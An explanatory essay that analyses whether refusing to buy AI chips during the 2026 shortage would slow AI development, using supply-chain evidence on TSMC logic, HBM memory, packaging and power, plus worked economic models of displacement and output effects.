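# Would refusing to buy AI chips slow AI development when manufacturing capacity is scarce?

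## What does the claim say, and how are AI chips made and sold?

AI accelerators are chips built for the calculations that train and run AI models. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best known. Google designs its own accelerators, called TPUs, and Amazon designs Trainium. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced processors inside accelerators, and three companies make the special memory used beside those processors. In 2026 buyers want more accelerators than these suppliers can deliver.

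During a shortage, a company might refuse to buy AI chips in order to slow AI development. If another buyer is waiting for the same chips, the refusal may only change who gets them.

### The claim and its rival

Written out as an argument, the claim that refusal achieves nothing has three premises:

- The factories already run at full capacity, so they will make the declined accelerators anyway.
- Other buyers want every accelerator that the refusing buyer releases, at about the current price, and have somewhere to run it.
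- The factories will not shrink, or grow more slowly, because one buyer leaves.

If all of this holds, a refusal changes who owns the accelerators but not how many there are. The conclusion that AI development does not slow also depends on the assumption that the new owner would advance AI about as fast as the refusing buyer would have.

People assume this argument more often than they make it. *What if we stopped making GPUs for a bit?*, a short forum post, asks whether a 95% drop in GPU production for a few years would delay AI, and its writer had not seen anyone discuss the question. Even that post considers manufacturers choosing to stop production, rather than customers refusing to buy. Analysts and executives have published the argument's premises, but one at a time and usually for other purposes.

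Some sources state plainly that capacity is full and buyers are waiting. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, a March 2026 report by the research firm SemiAnalysis, says the largest cloud companies ("hyperscalers" such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google) are ready to spend even more if the silicon becomes available. SemiAnalysis' founder, Dylan Patel, made nearly the whole claim in *Dylan Patel*, an August 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (no relation). He said that laboratories that hold back their best models earn less from each unit of computing power, and so lose some of their ability to outbid everyone else for more of it. He also thought that almost anyone could make a profit at ordinary rental prices by downloading a free model and selling access to it, which would make a replacement buyer easy to find.

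A replacement buyer needs more than money. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025), a note on the market for used accelerators, points out that anyone who takes over a chip also needs power, cooling, networking and the expertise to operate it, which limits the potential buyers to companies that already have these.

The best support for the belief that factories will not shrink is how slowly they change. *TSMC Risk*, a January 2026 Stratechery essay, quotes TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, on his plan to invest $52–56 billion that year. He said a new plant takes two to three years to build, so the money would add almost nothing to output in 2026 and only a little in 2027; he was aiming at 2028 and 2029. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a longer estimate of three to five years. Nearly all of a chip factory's costs are the building and its machines, which cost the owner the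 same whether or not they are in use, so losing any single customer would not give TSMC a reason to shut down a plant it has already paid for.

The opposing claim is about the plants that TSMC has not yet paid for. Suppliers decide how much to build by estimating future orders. A withdrawn order lowers that estimate, the price they can charge, or the money they have for expansion. They then build less than they otherwise would, so fewer accelerators exist a few years later.

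The published statements on this side are clearer, although they too are about something else. Stratechery attributes the present shortage to TSMC's caution. TSMC's yearly investment fell slightly in both 2023 and 2024, while the cloud companies were raising theirs after the release of ChatGPT. Before committing to the 2026 figure, Wei spent three or four months asking his customers, and their customers, whether the demand was real. A hyperscaler that had decided to stop buying would be one of the firms he asked. In *Jensen Huang*, an interview of April 2026, Dwarkesh Patel asked Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, how the industry could keep doubling its output. "You just need a demand signal," Huang replied, adding that no bottleneck would last more than two or three years. In *The AI Supply Chain Tug of War*, the investor David Cahn says the large technology companies absorb the risk that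 demand for AI disappoints, which drives their suppliers to invest more and more. If one of these companies stopped buying chips, some of that risk would go back to the suppliers.

None of this settles how strong the effect is. Huang sells accelerators and has an interest in seeming able to supply any quantity, and his interviewer said other guests had told him the opposite. TSMC's investment history shows that expected demand governs capacity, but also that two years of surging orders from cloud companies barely changed the company's expectations. If TSMC gave those orders so little weight, it may also give little weight to losing one customer, especially when many others are waiting to buy.

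Both claims can be true, but for different periods. The number of accelerators made over the coming year depends on plants that already exist, so there is a strong case that refusing to buy chips would only send them to other buyers. The number made in 2029 depends on decisions that suppliers are making now, based partly on who intends to buy.

### One accelerator, from design to server

Nvidia and AMD design their own AI accelerators, and Broadcom works with large data-centre operators, including Google, on chips for the operators' own use. None of these companies manufactures the chips. They send their designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips for other firms, and pay it for finished wafers, the silicon discs that the foundry cuts into individual processors, or dies. TSMC, the largest foundry, has the vast majority of the world's capacity at the 5- and 3-nanometre generations, according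 to the research organisation Epoch AI. The industry calls these two generations and the newer 2-nanometre one leading-edge logic.

The industry measures computing capacity by the electricity it draws, and one gigawatt is roughly the output of a big nuclear reactor. Dwarkesh Patel recalled his guest's estimate that making one gigawatt of Nvidia's Vera Rubin generation takes about 55,000 wafers of 3-nanometre logic, 6,000 of 5-nanometre logic and 170,000 of memory.

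The memory is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory dies and placed beside the processor so that data reaches it quickly. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make essentially all of it. Advanced packaging then joins the processor and its HBM into one unit. TSMC calls its process for this CoWoS. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of how few firms control each input to AI, Akimitsu (2026) finds that one company does close to 90% of the packaging that current accelerators need.

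These steps happen in sequence, and a chip can wait between them. According to Epoch AI, at the end of September 2025 some of Nvidia's Blackwell chips had used logic wafers but not yet any HBM or packaging. An accelerator is useless without memory, so whichever input runs out first limits how many can be finished. Economists call that input the binding constraint, and while it binds, adding more of the other inputs doesn't increase production.

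The packaged chip goes onto a board, which goes into a server. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) distinguishes server makers that sell under their own names, such as Dell, Hewlett Packard and Supermicro, from those that build to order for other brands, such as Quanta and Foxconn. The servers are installed in racks, which the cloud company buys. It also has to supply the building, cooling and electricity, which are not included in the roughly $53 billion that Epoch AI estimates four leading designers spent on components in 2025.

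Payments therefore run up the chain from the data centre to the server maker and the designer, and from the designer to TSMC and the memory companies. Companies also commit to purchases before they pay for them. In April 2026 Dwarkesh Patel put Nvidia's purchase commitments for logic, memory and packaging at almost $100 billion, and cited a SemiAnalysis report that they would reach $250 billion. Huang confirmed that the commitments were enormous and said that others were implicit. He said he tells the heads of supplier companies how big the industry will become, and they invest because they trust him to sell what they make. He also said that Nvidia and TSMC work together without a legal contract. An outsider therefore cannot easily tell how much Nvidia could cancel, or at what cost, if its customers left.

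Foundries buy their equipment from other companies. ASML, a Dutch firm, is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and the German company Carl Zeiss makes their mirrors. Dylan Patel compared this supply chain to a whip because changes in demand take a long time to reach the far end. Early in 2026, he said, people at Zeiss did not think they would need mirrors for 100 machines a year by 2030, but by August they did. A fall in demand would presumably take a similar time to reach them.

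### Orders, allocations and rent

According to Huang, customers give Nvidia forecasts because chips and data centres both take a long time to build, but a forecast secures nothing until the customer places a purchase order. Nvidia then fills orders in the sequence they arrived, though it may pass over a customer whose data centre is not ready. He says it does not auction chips to the highest bidder or raise a price it has quoted. This is the seller's own account, which Huang gave while denying that Nvidia favours smaller cloud companies. If the account is accurate, one customer's withdrawal does not lower Nvidia's price, and every customer behind it in the queue moves up a place.

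A customer's allocation is the share of scarce output that a supplier assigns to it. Allocations limit even Nvidia's own teams. Bryan Catanzaro, who leads research teams there, told Fortune (2026) that when he asks Huang for more GPUs, the answer is sometimes that they "are sold". Rationing also distorts orders, because customers who suspect that a supplier is playing favourites may order more than they need, as Fortune (2024) noted during an earlier shortage. Some buyers who appear to be waiting for a chip that another customer gives up could therefore not want it, which would weaken the claim that someone always takes it.

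Foundries also allocate capacity among chip designers. If Google cancelled wafers for its TPUs, TSMC could offer that capacity to Nvidia or to a company that makes phone processors. Refusing to buy wafers can therefore reduce the total number of AI chips made, provided that the phone company outbids the other AI firms.

A prepayment is money a customer pays before delivery. It helps the supplier pay for expansion and makes it expensive for the customer to back out. The public evidence that chip buyers prepay is weak. TweakTown's *NVIDIA is the 'GPU cartel'* repeats a complaint by the head of Groq, a rival chip startup, that Nvidia's customers had to pay a year in advance. Deposits are easier to find elsewhere in the build-out. In a March 2026 interview, Dwarkesh Patel's *Dylan Patel*, Dylan Patel said that a big part of the roughly $180 billion Google planned to invest in 2026 went on deposits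 for power turbines due in 2028 and 2029.

Many AI laboratories rent chips instead of buying them. Carpinelli and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic do not own large data centres and buy computing as a service from cloud companies. Small customers pay by the hour for each GPU, which works badly in a shortage. According to *Possible Futures for Cloud Cost Models* (2025), even a customer whose quota request has been granted may find no machines free. Large customers sign contracts with a minimum spend and reserved capacity. In the big partnership deals, according to Axios' *How the currency of the AI economy actually works* (2026), the laboratory pays for reserved GPUs, network bandwidth and storage, but never for the building. Dylan Patel says most of OpenAI's contracts run for five years.

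OpenAI is now developing its own chips, and Anthropic is buying TPUs from Google. But for an AI lab, "refusing to buy" still mostly means refusing to rent, and the effect depends on when the lab refuses.

Suppose first that a laboratory lets an old contract to rent AI chips lapse. This removes no hardware, because the chips are already installed in a data centre and the owner rents them to another customer. Finding one was easy in early 2026, when some laboratories were signing two- and three-year deals for Nvidia's H100, a chip dating from 2022, at up to $2.40 an hour. Running an H100 cost about $1.40 an hour over five years.

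A laboratory that declines a new contract may have more effect, since customers commit to most capacity well before anyone builds it. Dylan Patel told Dwarkesh Patel in August that a typical cloud company signs a customer first, then uses that commitment to borrow the money to build. Without the contract, the company may not get the loan, and without the loan it can't order chips from Nvidia. The chips would still go to the next firm in the queue this year, but suppliers would lose one of the commitments on which they base their plans. Meta and SpaceX are exceptions, because they can build from their own balance sheets and look for a tenant afterwards.

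Dylan Patel estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together are taking about 30% of the computing capacity added in 2026 and will take 40–50% of the capacity added the following year.

### Supply, demand and a small example

Demand is the quantity that buyers want at a given price, and supply is the quantity that sellers provide at that price. In a hypothetical market, a factory can make 100 accelerators this year and charges $30,000 for each, but buyers want 130 at that price. The 30 accelerators it cannot supply are excess demand. One customer who was due to receive ten now refuses them.

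| | Before the refusal | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators wanted at $30,000 | 130 | 120 |
| Accelerators made | 100 | 100 |
| Excess demand | 30 | 20 |
| Price at which buyers would want exactly 100 | $39,000 | $36,000 |

The last row requires an assumption about the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which the quantity buyers want falls when the price rises by 1%. The table uses an elasticity of one, which means that buyers as a group spend the same total whatever the price. Buyers who will pay almost anything have a lower elasticity, so the price must rise further before the queue disappears.

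A seller who keeps the price at $30,000, as Huang says Nvidia does, only ends up with a shorter queue, while one who charges as much as buyers will pay loses $3,000 a chip. The real supply chain has both kinds of seller. Dylan Patel says memory companies have raised their prices very quickly and TSMC has raised its prices very slowly.

The elasticity of supply is the percentage by which output rises when the price rises by 1%. For this factory it is zero within the year, because the plant is full and nobody can build another in time. Over several years it is higher. Suppose the owner was planning a plant for 200 accelerators a year, including ten for the customer who has just left, and now cuts the plan to 196. Four of those ten accelerators are never made, and other buyers take the other six. The output effect, which is the fall in total production for each accelerator the customer refuses,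 is then 0.4, and the displacement, which is the share that other buyers take, is 0.6. In the first year, the output effect was zero and the displacement was one.

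## Is manufacturing capacity fully used, and which step limits output?

In the example above, refusing ten accelerators changed nothing in the first year because the factory was already full. A real accelerator passes through several factories with different owners, and some are fuller than others. Only one of them needs to be full for a refusal to achieve nothing this year.

### Why idle machines do not refute the claim

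If a year's supply of logic is enough for L accelerators, the memory for H and the packaging for P, the industry can finish at most min(L, H, P) accelerators that year. The binding constraint is whichever supply is enough for the fewest accelerators.

Suppose the industry in the example has enough logic capacity for 140 accelerators, memory capacity for 120 and packaging capacity for 100, so it makes 100. The next year, packaging capacity grows by half and the other two stay the same.

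| | First year: enough for | Share used | Second year: enough for | Share used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 140 | 71% | 140 | 86% |
| Memory | 120 | 83% | 120 | 100% |
| Packaging | 100 | 100% | 150 | 80% |
| Accelerators made | 100 | | 120 | |

Packaging capacity grew by 50% but output by only 20%, because memory ran out first. A fifth of the packaging capacity is now idle while customers wait for accelerators. If one customer declines ten accelerators, the memory for those ten goes to the next customers in the queue, and the industry still makes 120. To show that a refusal cuts this year's output, one would have to find spare capacity in all three steps at once, or a queue shorter than the refused order.

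### How much of each input AI uses

Chip designers do not publish how much of each input they use. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how Epoch estimated the amounts for Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon. Epoch first infers from company revenue how many accelerators each designer sold in a quarter, and adds those made but not yet sold. It converts that number into logic wafers, packaging wafers and memory, using estimated specifications for each chip model. Because these inputs go into a chip well before it is sold, Epoch counts logic about ten weeks before the sale, and packaging and memory about eight weeks before. It then divides the amount of each input by the world's supply.

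Some of the supply figures are more reliable than others. TSMC reports its revenue for each process generation, so the researchers can estimate wafer output by dividing that revenue by an estimated price per wafer. In the last quarter of 2025, TSMC earned $8.01 billion from 3-nanometre wafers, which implies about 400,000 wafers at $20,000 each. SemiAnalysis separately estimated 385,000. But TSMC does not disclose its packaging capacity, so the researchers interpolate linearly between outside analysts' year-end figures. They measure HBM in dollars and take the size of the market from Micron, which put it at $35 billion in 2025.

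By this method, the four designers used about 90% of the world's HBM in 2025, 87% of TSMC's CoWoS packaging and 10% of leading-edge logic. An earlier estimate, also by Epoch AI, put their share at over 90% of both CoWoS and HBM, and about 12% of logic. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) gives 11% for logic and reports that the CoWoS share had fallen to roughly 80–85%.

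Estimates of packaging use differ mostly because they cover different dates. The four designers used 99% of CoWoS capacity in the first quarter of 2025, then 83%, 86% and 84% in the next three. The 80–85% figure is for those later quarters, and the 87% figure is the average for the year. The earlier estimate is higher partly because it was based on a smaller supply, around 600,000 wafers from about November 2024 to November 2025, while the later figures imply about 640,000 for the calendar year. The earlier estimate for logic is higher partly for the same reason, as the estimated world supply has since risen from 3.2–3.5 million wafers to about 3.8 million.

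These percentages don't show how much of total capacity was in use. The 16% of CoWoS capacity that the four designers did not use in late 2025 could have gone to designers outside the study, stood idle, or reflected an error in the estimate. Epoch AI thinks it was probably a mix of other companies' AI chips and some unused capacity. Makers of phones, PCs and networking equipment were using most of the 90% of logic capacity that did not go to AI.

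### From packaging to memory

Packaging was the first step to run short. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, dates the shortage to 2023, and it was still severe at the end of 2024. During 2025, TSMC expanded its CoWoS packaging capacity from about 39,000 wafers a month to about 66,000, and memory became the tighter constraint.

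| Share of world supply used by the four designers | Q4 2024 | Q1 2025 | Q4 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS packaging | 98% | 99% | 84% |
| HBM | 64% | 85% | 97% |

The packaging shortage ended earlier for some chips than for others. Nvidia's Blackwell chips need a newer version of the process, CoWoS-L, which stayed in short supply. Most other accelerators use the older CoWoS-S, and by mid-2025 the industry was reporting a build-up of CoWoS-S inventory.

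The supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) tightened for two reasons. First, newer accelerators use far more of it. Nvidia's H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM and its B300 has 288. Nvidia's spending on HBM nearly tripled between 2024 and 2025, while the market only doubled. Second, American export controls took effect in December 2024 and shut out most Chinese buyers. Chinese companies had stockpiled HBM just before, with Samsung alone shipping them an estimated 7 million stacks that month. American chip designers then bought the HBM that Chinese companies would have bought.

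The 97% for late 2025 overstates how much memory was going into accelerators, because it includes HBM that Nvidia had bought but not yet used. Nvidia held $3.8 billion of raw materials in January 2026. On Epoch AI's middle assumptions, about $1 billion of that was HBM acquired in the last quarter of 2025, or roughly 9% of the quarter's supply. A company stockpiling an input probably expects it to stay scarce, so the stockpile is consistent with a shortage. But Nvidia could have built somewhat more accelerators from the memory it had, if nothing else had limited production.

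Micron's chief executive said in December 2025 that memory supply would remain "substantially short of the demand for the foreseeable future", and his counterpart at SK Hynix has said the shortage could continue until 2030. Both companies benefit when customers believe this and sign longer contracts, so the customers' behavior is better evidence. In May 2026 Epoch AI described SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron as effectively sold out, and noted reports that major customers had offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines, including the lithography machines. Customers would have no reason to make that offer if they could get enough memory through ordinary orders. Epoch expected memory to remain a bottleneck through 2027.

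### Did logic become the limit in 2026?

In 2024 and 2025, an AI company that needed more logic chips could usually get them by outbidding a phone or PC maker for manufacturing capacity. Apple probably used more 3-nanometre wafers than all four AI chip designers combined. CNAS argues that AI companies have little room left to grow this way, and much of its evidence is about the 3-nanometre production lines.

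Most accelerators sold in 2025 used the 5-nanometre generation. Nvidia's Vera Rubin and Google's newest TPU use 3-nanometre logic, so AI's demand is moving onto lines that were already busy. Dylan Patel estimated that each gigawatt of Vera Rubin takes 55,000 3-nanometre wafers. Ten gigawatts would then take 550,000, or about 30% of a year's world output at the rate of late 2025. AI's share of the newer lines could therefore exceed its 10% average across both generations.

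CNAS, citing SemiAnalysis, reports that TSMC was using about 70% of its 3-nanometre capacity in early 2025 and has been using near or above 100% since late that year. Utilisation can exceed 100% because TSMC has run machines past their planned capacity, partly by delaying maintenance. CNAS also reports that TSMC refused requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more capacity. Customers have booked the 2-nanometre lines through 2028 and have booked one planned plant in Arizona before construction has begun. Bookings are weaker evidence than utilisation because a shortage can inflate them, while utilisation counts wafers that TSMC actually made.

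CNAS opposes selling AI chips to China because, it argues, every chip sent there is one fewer for American companies. This is the same reasoning as the claim that a refused chip just goes to someone else. It depends on scarcity, so CNAS has a reason to stress how full the factories are. Still, its evidence comes largely from named executives and trade research, and TSMC's later reports are consistent with it. 周 (2026), in *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心*, reports that 3-nanometre chips rose from 25% of TSMC's revenue in the first quarter of 2026 to 33% in the third, while 5-nanometre chips fell from 36% to 28%.

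Packaging was also scarce in 2026, so the bottleneck did not simply move from memory to logic. SemiAnalysis called packaging "tight but easing" in March, but in July C.C. Wei told investors on TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that it was so tight it was limiting his customers' growth. He was answering an analyst's question about a rival packaging process, which he welcomed because it would help TSMC sell more wafers. His statement is more believable than most statements by suppliers because he was acknowledging that customers might have to take some of their business elsewhere. In the trade paper DigiTimes, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (Wang, 2026) reported Wei's remarks in July. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported there in September that 3-nanometre logic, 2-nanometre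 logic and packaging were all in short supply.

Companies also disagree about what is limiting them. On 24 March 2026, OpenAI's chief operating officer said the bottleneck was memory, and the same day a Broadcom manager said it was TSMC's production capacity. When analysts cut their forecast of Google's 2026 output from four million TPUs to three million, the reported reason was packaging. These explanations could all be right. Only one input limits the output of a single accelerator model, but that input can differ between designers because each has its own contracts and allocations. One designer may be short of wafers while another is short of memory.

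The first premise holds if at least one input is at full capacity for nearly every chip designer, and the evidence from 2026 supports that. Most recently, TSMC's chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, said on the company's 15 October call that demand for CoWoS remained strong, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). In April, Wei had said supply would not meet demand until 2027. In July, he would not guarantee that chips would still be short at the end of 2027, but he expected demand to be very strong until 2029 or 2030, perhaps with a dip along the way.

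Where released capacity goes depends on which input is scarce. HBM and CoWoS have few large uses outside AI, so if a buyer gives up some of either, it will almost certainly go into another AI accelerator. Logic wafers can also be used for phones and other products. Wei said in July that TSMC was working with its customers to balance wafers between AI accelerators and ordinary processors (CPUs), which AI data centres also need. CNAS says TSMC reserves capacity for long-standing customers such as Apple, even at lower prices, in case demand for AI collapses.

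### Full does not mean fixed

A factory running at capacity can still increase its output from one quarter to the next. TSMC's revenue was $46.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 16% more than in the second and almost $1 billion above the top of its forecast. Part of the growth came from the new 2-nanometre process, and revenue also depends on prices, but TSMC shipped more wafers too.

TSMC can raise output in several ways without a new building. According to the Chinese transcript of the October call in *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), it is converting 5-nanometre equipment to make 3-nanometre chips, shifting work between its 7-, 5- and 3-nanometre lines, and getting more wafers out of its existing plants. Packaging work can also go to outside firms that do similar work and are expanding.

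A higher yield, the share of chips that pass testing, also produces more accelerators from the same wafers. When a package fails, TSMC has to discard the processor and memory inside it, so better packaging saves processors and memory as well as packaging capacity. Yields on the Blackwell version of CoWoS started low and improved after a change to the production masks in late 2024.

Memory makers can switch production from ordinary memory to HBM, but CNAS says HBM takes three to four times as many wafers per gigabyte as standard memory. AI already accounts for most of the demand for the underlying memory chips, so memory makers can divert less supply from phones and PCs than they could two years ago.

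Output can also change while capacity stays the same, because different accelerators use different amounts of each input. The memory in one B300 would be enough for two of Nvidia's older H200s. If memory is the limit and a buyer of H200s replaces a buyer of B300s, the industry could make up to twice as many chips from that memory, although each would be less powerful. Total computing power is therefore a better measure of a refusal's effect than the number of accelerators.

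As designers adopt bigger packages, the number of accelerators will grow more slowly than the number of packaging wafers. The estimates that Epoch AI uses put CoWoS capacity at 90,000–110,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, up from 65,000–75,000 a year earlier, or growth of about 43% between the midpoints. TSMC already makes packages 5.5 times the area that a lithography machine can print in one exposure, according to 周, and plans one of 14 times that area for 2028, with room for up to 20 stacks of HBM. The larger package would take up about two and a half times as much of each wafer.

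The first premise therefore holds only in a weaker form. In 2026 the factories are close to full, but they can still increase output a little within the year, and customers are pressing them to do so. Losing one customer would probably not reduce that pressure much, given the gap between supply and demand, which Wei described in July as "so big".

### Are chips waiting for power?

If buildings, cooling and electricity are scarcer than chips, a refusal has different effects, even when every chip factory is full.

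In January 2026 Wei told investors that "the bottleneck is TSMC's wafer supply, not the power consumption". According to the summary in Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, he had asked the big cloud companies about this, and they said they had begun planning their power five or six years earlier and asked him to solve the silicon problem first. Their answer may be unreliable, because a cloud company that wants more wafers is unlikely to tell its supplier that it couldn't use them.

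TSMC seems to have seen the problem. Wei said in July that the company was following the progress of AI data centres, down to the buildings and racks, to make sure its chips would not sit in inventory. By October, according to 张, it had sent its own teams to inspect construction and electricity supply at American sites, and Wei said the results were good. These inspections are stronger evidence than the customers' assurances, because TSMC would lose a great deal by building plants for chips that nobody could switch on. But TSMC has not published what its teams found, and Wei was speaking to investors who wanted to hear that demand was sound.

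Some buyers have said the same. In February 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the bottleneck "goes back and forth" and was chips again. His colleague who blamed memory in March added that power had been the bottleneck in the past. Their statements match the CNAS account, in which power was the most common limit in 2024 and 2025 and chips are the tightest in 2026.

The evidence on the other side comes from individual companies. In late 2025, Microsoft still described energy as its main concern. Huang's statement that Nvidia may pass over a customer whose data centre is not ready implies that some customers' data centres are not ready. Neither statement shows how many accelerators are waiting to be installed.

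Nvidia's inventory is an imperfect measure of how many AI chips are sitting unused. In January 2026 the company held $8.8 billion of finished goods, valued at what they cost to make. Epoch AI attributes about $2.45 billion of this to some 700,000 H200s that Nvidia hoped to sell in China and was waiting for permission to export. It assumes that Nvidia would ship most of the rest within about a quarter. Any accelerators that cloud companies had bought and left in warehouses would be in those companies' accounts instead of Nvidia's, and the companies do not report them separately.

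CNAS points out that the H100, an older chip, costs more to rent than it did several years ago, and takes this as a sign that chips are scarce. But the rent also covers space in a data center with electricity, so a shortage of that space would raise it too.

Chips were probably the tighter limit for the industry as a whole in 2026, and power for some companies. If Nvidia sells to another customer when one lacks electricity, a local power shortage changes where accelerators run but has little effect on how many run. Power would limit the total if most customers lacked it at the same time, which CNAS thinks could happen if the United States prevented its companies from building data centres in allied countries.

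Suppose factories make 100 accelerators this year and the world's data centres have room for 120 more, including ten places that belong to a company that refuses to buy any. If that company leaves its places empty, the other companies still have room for 110, so all 100 accelerators go into use. Now suppose there is room for only 90, including the same ten places. If the company leaves them empty, only 80 accelerators can run. If it rents them to someone else, 90 can run, the same number as if it had never refused.

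When electricity is the limit, a company that refuses to buy chips reduces the computing power in use only if it also keeps its data-centre space and electricity off the market. Few companies are in a position to do that. An AI laboratory that rents its computing has no sites to hold back, and a cloud company would have to keep paying for a powered building it left empty. A buyer that foresees a power shortage may also order fewer chips. CNAS notes that this gives manufacturers less reason to expand, so a shortage of electricity today can reduce the number of chips that exist several years later.

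## When one buyer withdraws, how much does total output fall?

The output effect of 0.4 in the earlier example was an assumption. In a market where the price adjusts until buyers want exactly as much as sellers make, the output effect depends on how strongly production and the other buyers' demand respond to price, and on those buyers' share of the market. The elasticities in the chip examples here are illustrative, not estimates.

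### Deriving the output effect

Call the elasticity of supply e, the other buyers' elasticity of demand d, and their share of all purchases s. Suppose sellers make Q accelerators a year and one buyer declines a small number of them, r. At the old price nobody wants those r accelerators, so the price falls by some fraction x. The lower price does two things:

- Sellers make less. Their output falls by e × x × Q.
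- The other buyers buy more. They were buying s × Q, so their purchases rise by d × x × s × Q.

The price stops falling when these two responses account for all the declined accelerators:

e × x × Q + d × x × s × Q = r

The output effect is the sellers' part of that total. Both parts contain x × Q, which cancels out and leaves:

output effect = e / (e + d × s)

The remainder, d × s / (e + d × s), is the displacement.

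If a buyer who would have bought 10 of 100 accelerators withdraws, s is 0.9. With e at 0.2 and d at 1, the price falls by about 9%. Sellers cut output by a fifth of that percentage, or 1.8 accelerators. The other buyers, who had been taking 90, take 8.2 more.

| Elasticity of supply (e) | Elasticity of demand (d) | Fall in price | Fewer made | Taken by others | Output effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
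| 0 | 1 | 11% | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 9% | 1.8 | 8.2 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 1 | 3% | 6.9 | 3.1 | 0.69 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 21% | 4.3 | 5.7 | 0.43 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 3% | 0.7 | 9.3 | 0.07 |

The last two rows show that the fall in output depends on how readily the other buyers buy more when the price drops. If they are reluctant, the price has to fall a long way before they take the spare accelerators, so sellers cut production more than they would if a small discount were enough. If production can't change (e is zero), output doesn't fall whatever the value of d, and the other buyers' eagerness affects only how much money the seller loses.

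Dividing the formula through by e shows that only the ratio of d to e matters, so the output effect stays the same if both double. Refusing to buy therefore doesn't necessarily work better in the long run. Factories have more time to adjust, but so do buyers, who can build data centres and find new uses for cheap computing. The output effect grows over time only if supply becomes flexible faster than demand does.

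The formula is exact only for very small withdrawals. When a buyer withdraws 10 of 100 accelerators, a full calculation with both elasticities held constant gives 0.17 and 0.68 instead of 0.18 and 0.69.

### Does a bigger buyer have a bigger effect?

A bigger buyer leaves a smaller share of the market to everyone else, which lowers s and raises the output effect. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using 10–15% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half. These are shares of chips already running, so they are only a rough guide to shares of new purchases.

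Suppose a group with half the market declines one accelerator, with e at 0.2 and d at 1. Total output falls by 0.29 accelerators, compared with 0.18 when the buyer with a tenth of the market declines one. The effect shrinks as the group declines more chips, because the other buyers' share of the market rises. If the whole group left, output would fall by an average of about 0.22 accelerators for each one declined. Total output would then fall by 11%, compared with less than 2% if the smaller buyer left, but nearly all of that difference comes from the number of accelerators refused. Other buyers would still take most of the chips a large coalition refused, unless it included almost every buyer.

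### When sellers ration instead of changing the price

The formula assumes that the price falls when a buyer withdraws. If the price stays fixed, as Huang says Nvidia's does, the effect on output depends more on how many buyers are waiting than on any elasticity.

The factory in the earlier example has capacity for 100 accelerators and orders for 130 at $30,000 each. If a customer withdraws an order for 20, orders fall to 110 and the factory still makes 100. If the customer withdraws an order for 40 instead, orders fall to 90, and the factory makes only 90 unless it cuts the price. If the elasticity of demand is one, cutting the price to $27,000 would sell all 100.

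At a fixed price, withdrawing orders for the first 30 accelerators doesn't reduce output, because excess demand is 30. Each accelerator withdrawn after that reduces output by one. Withdrawing orders for 40 therefore reduces output by 10, an average of 0.25 per accelerator withdrawn.

If the seller had divided its 100 accelerators in proportion to orders, this customer would have received only 31 of the 40 it ordered, so the ten-unit fall in output is about a third of what it would have received. If customers had padded their orders by 15 in total, the true excess demand would be only 15, and withdrawing orders for 20 would reduce output by five.

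Refusals also have a cumulative effect. If one buyer withdraws an order for 20 accelerators, output stays the same but the queue shrinks from 30 to 10. If a second buyer then withdraws an order for 20, output falls by 10, which neither withdrawal would have caused alone.

Vegetarians have faced a similar question about thresholds. In *Comments on Compassion, by the Pound*, Tomasik (2009) points out that one person's shopping is extremely unlikely to change how many animals farmers raise, because farmers produce and sell in bulk. When it does change the number, it changes it by a whole batch. Multiplying the small chance by the large change gives an expected effect close to the average effect.

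This reasoning works for a shopper who has no idea how near the next threshold is, but a chip buyer in 2026 knows more than that. TSMC is far from meeting demand, and Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that Anthropic's server capacity was not keeping up with demand, leaving paying customers with usage limits and outages. A buyer who thought there was a 5% chance that the queue had already disappeared would expect output to fall by about 0.05 chips for each chip they didn't buy.

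Many buyers may leave the queue for AI chips at once if they start to expect less demand for AI. According to Axios, AI laboratories often have to buy computing power before they know how many customers they will have, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there was "no hedge on earth" against buying too much. Much of the queue therefore depends on expectations of the same future demand.

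### Sellers with market power

The formula also assumes many competing sellers, each too small to influence the price, but Nvidia and TSMC are large enough to do so. To sell one more accelerator, a seller that large may have to lower the price of all the others, so it makes that accelerator only if the extra revenue, after this loss, is more than the cost of making it.

Suppose an accelerator costs $6,000 to make, factories can make at most 100, and buyers take five fewer for every $1,000 added to the price. At $30,000, buyers want 100. The table compares a group of competing manufacturers with a single seller that owns all the same factories. Both can now change their prices freely.

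| Accelerators withdrawn | Competing manufacturers: made | Price | Single seller: made | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | $30,000 | 100 | $30,000 |
| 20 | 100 | $26,000 | 100 | $26,000 |
| 30 | 100 | $24,000 | 95 | $25,000 |
| 40 | 100 | $22,000 | 90 | $24,000 |

Competing manufacturers keep making 100 accelerators because each still sells for far more than the $6,000 it costs to make. A single seller also makes 100 for withdrawals of up to 20. With 30 withdrawn, it would make a profit of $1.8 million by selling 100 at $24,000 each, but $1.805 million by selling 95 at $25,000, so it makes only 95. A refusal to buy can therefore reduce output when the seller has market power, even if the factories already exist and could run profitably.

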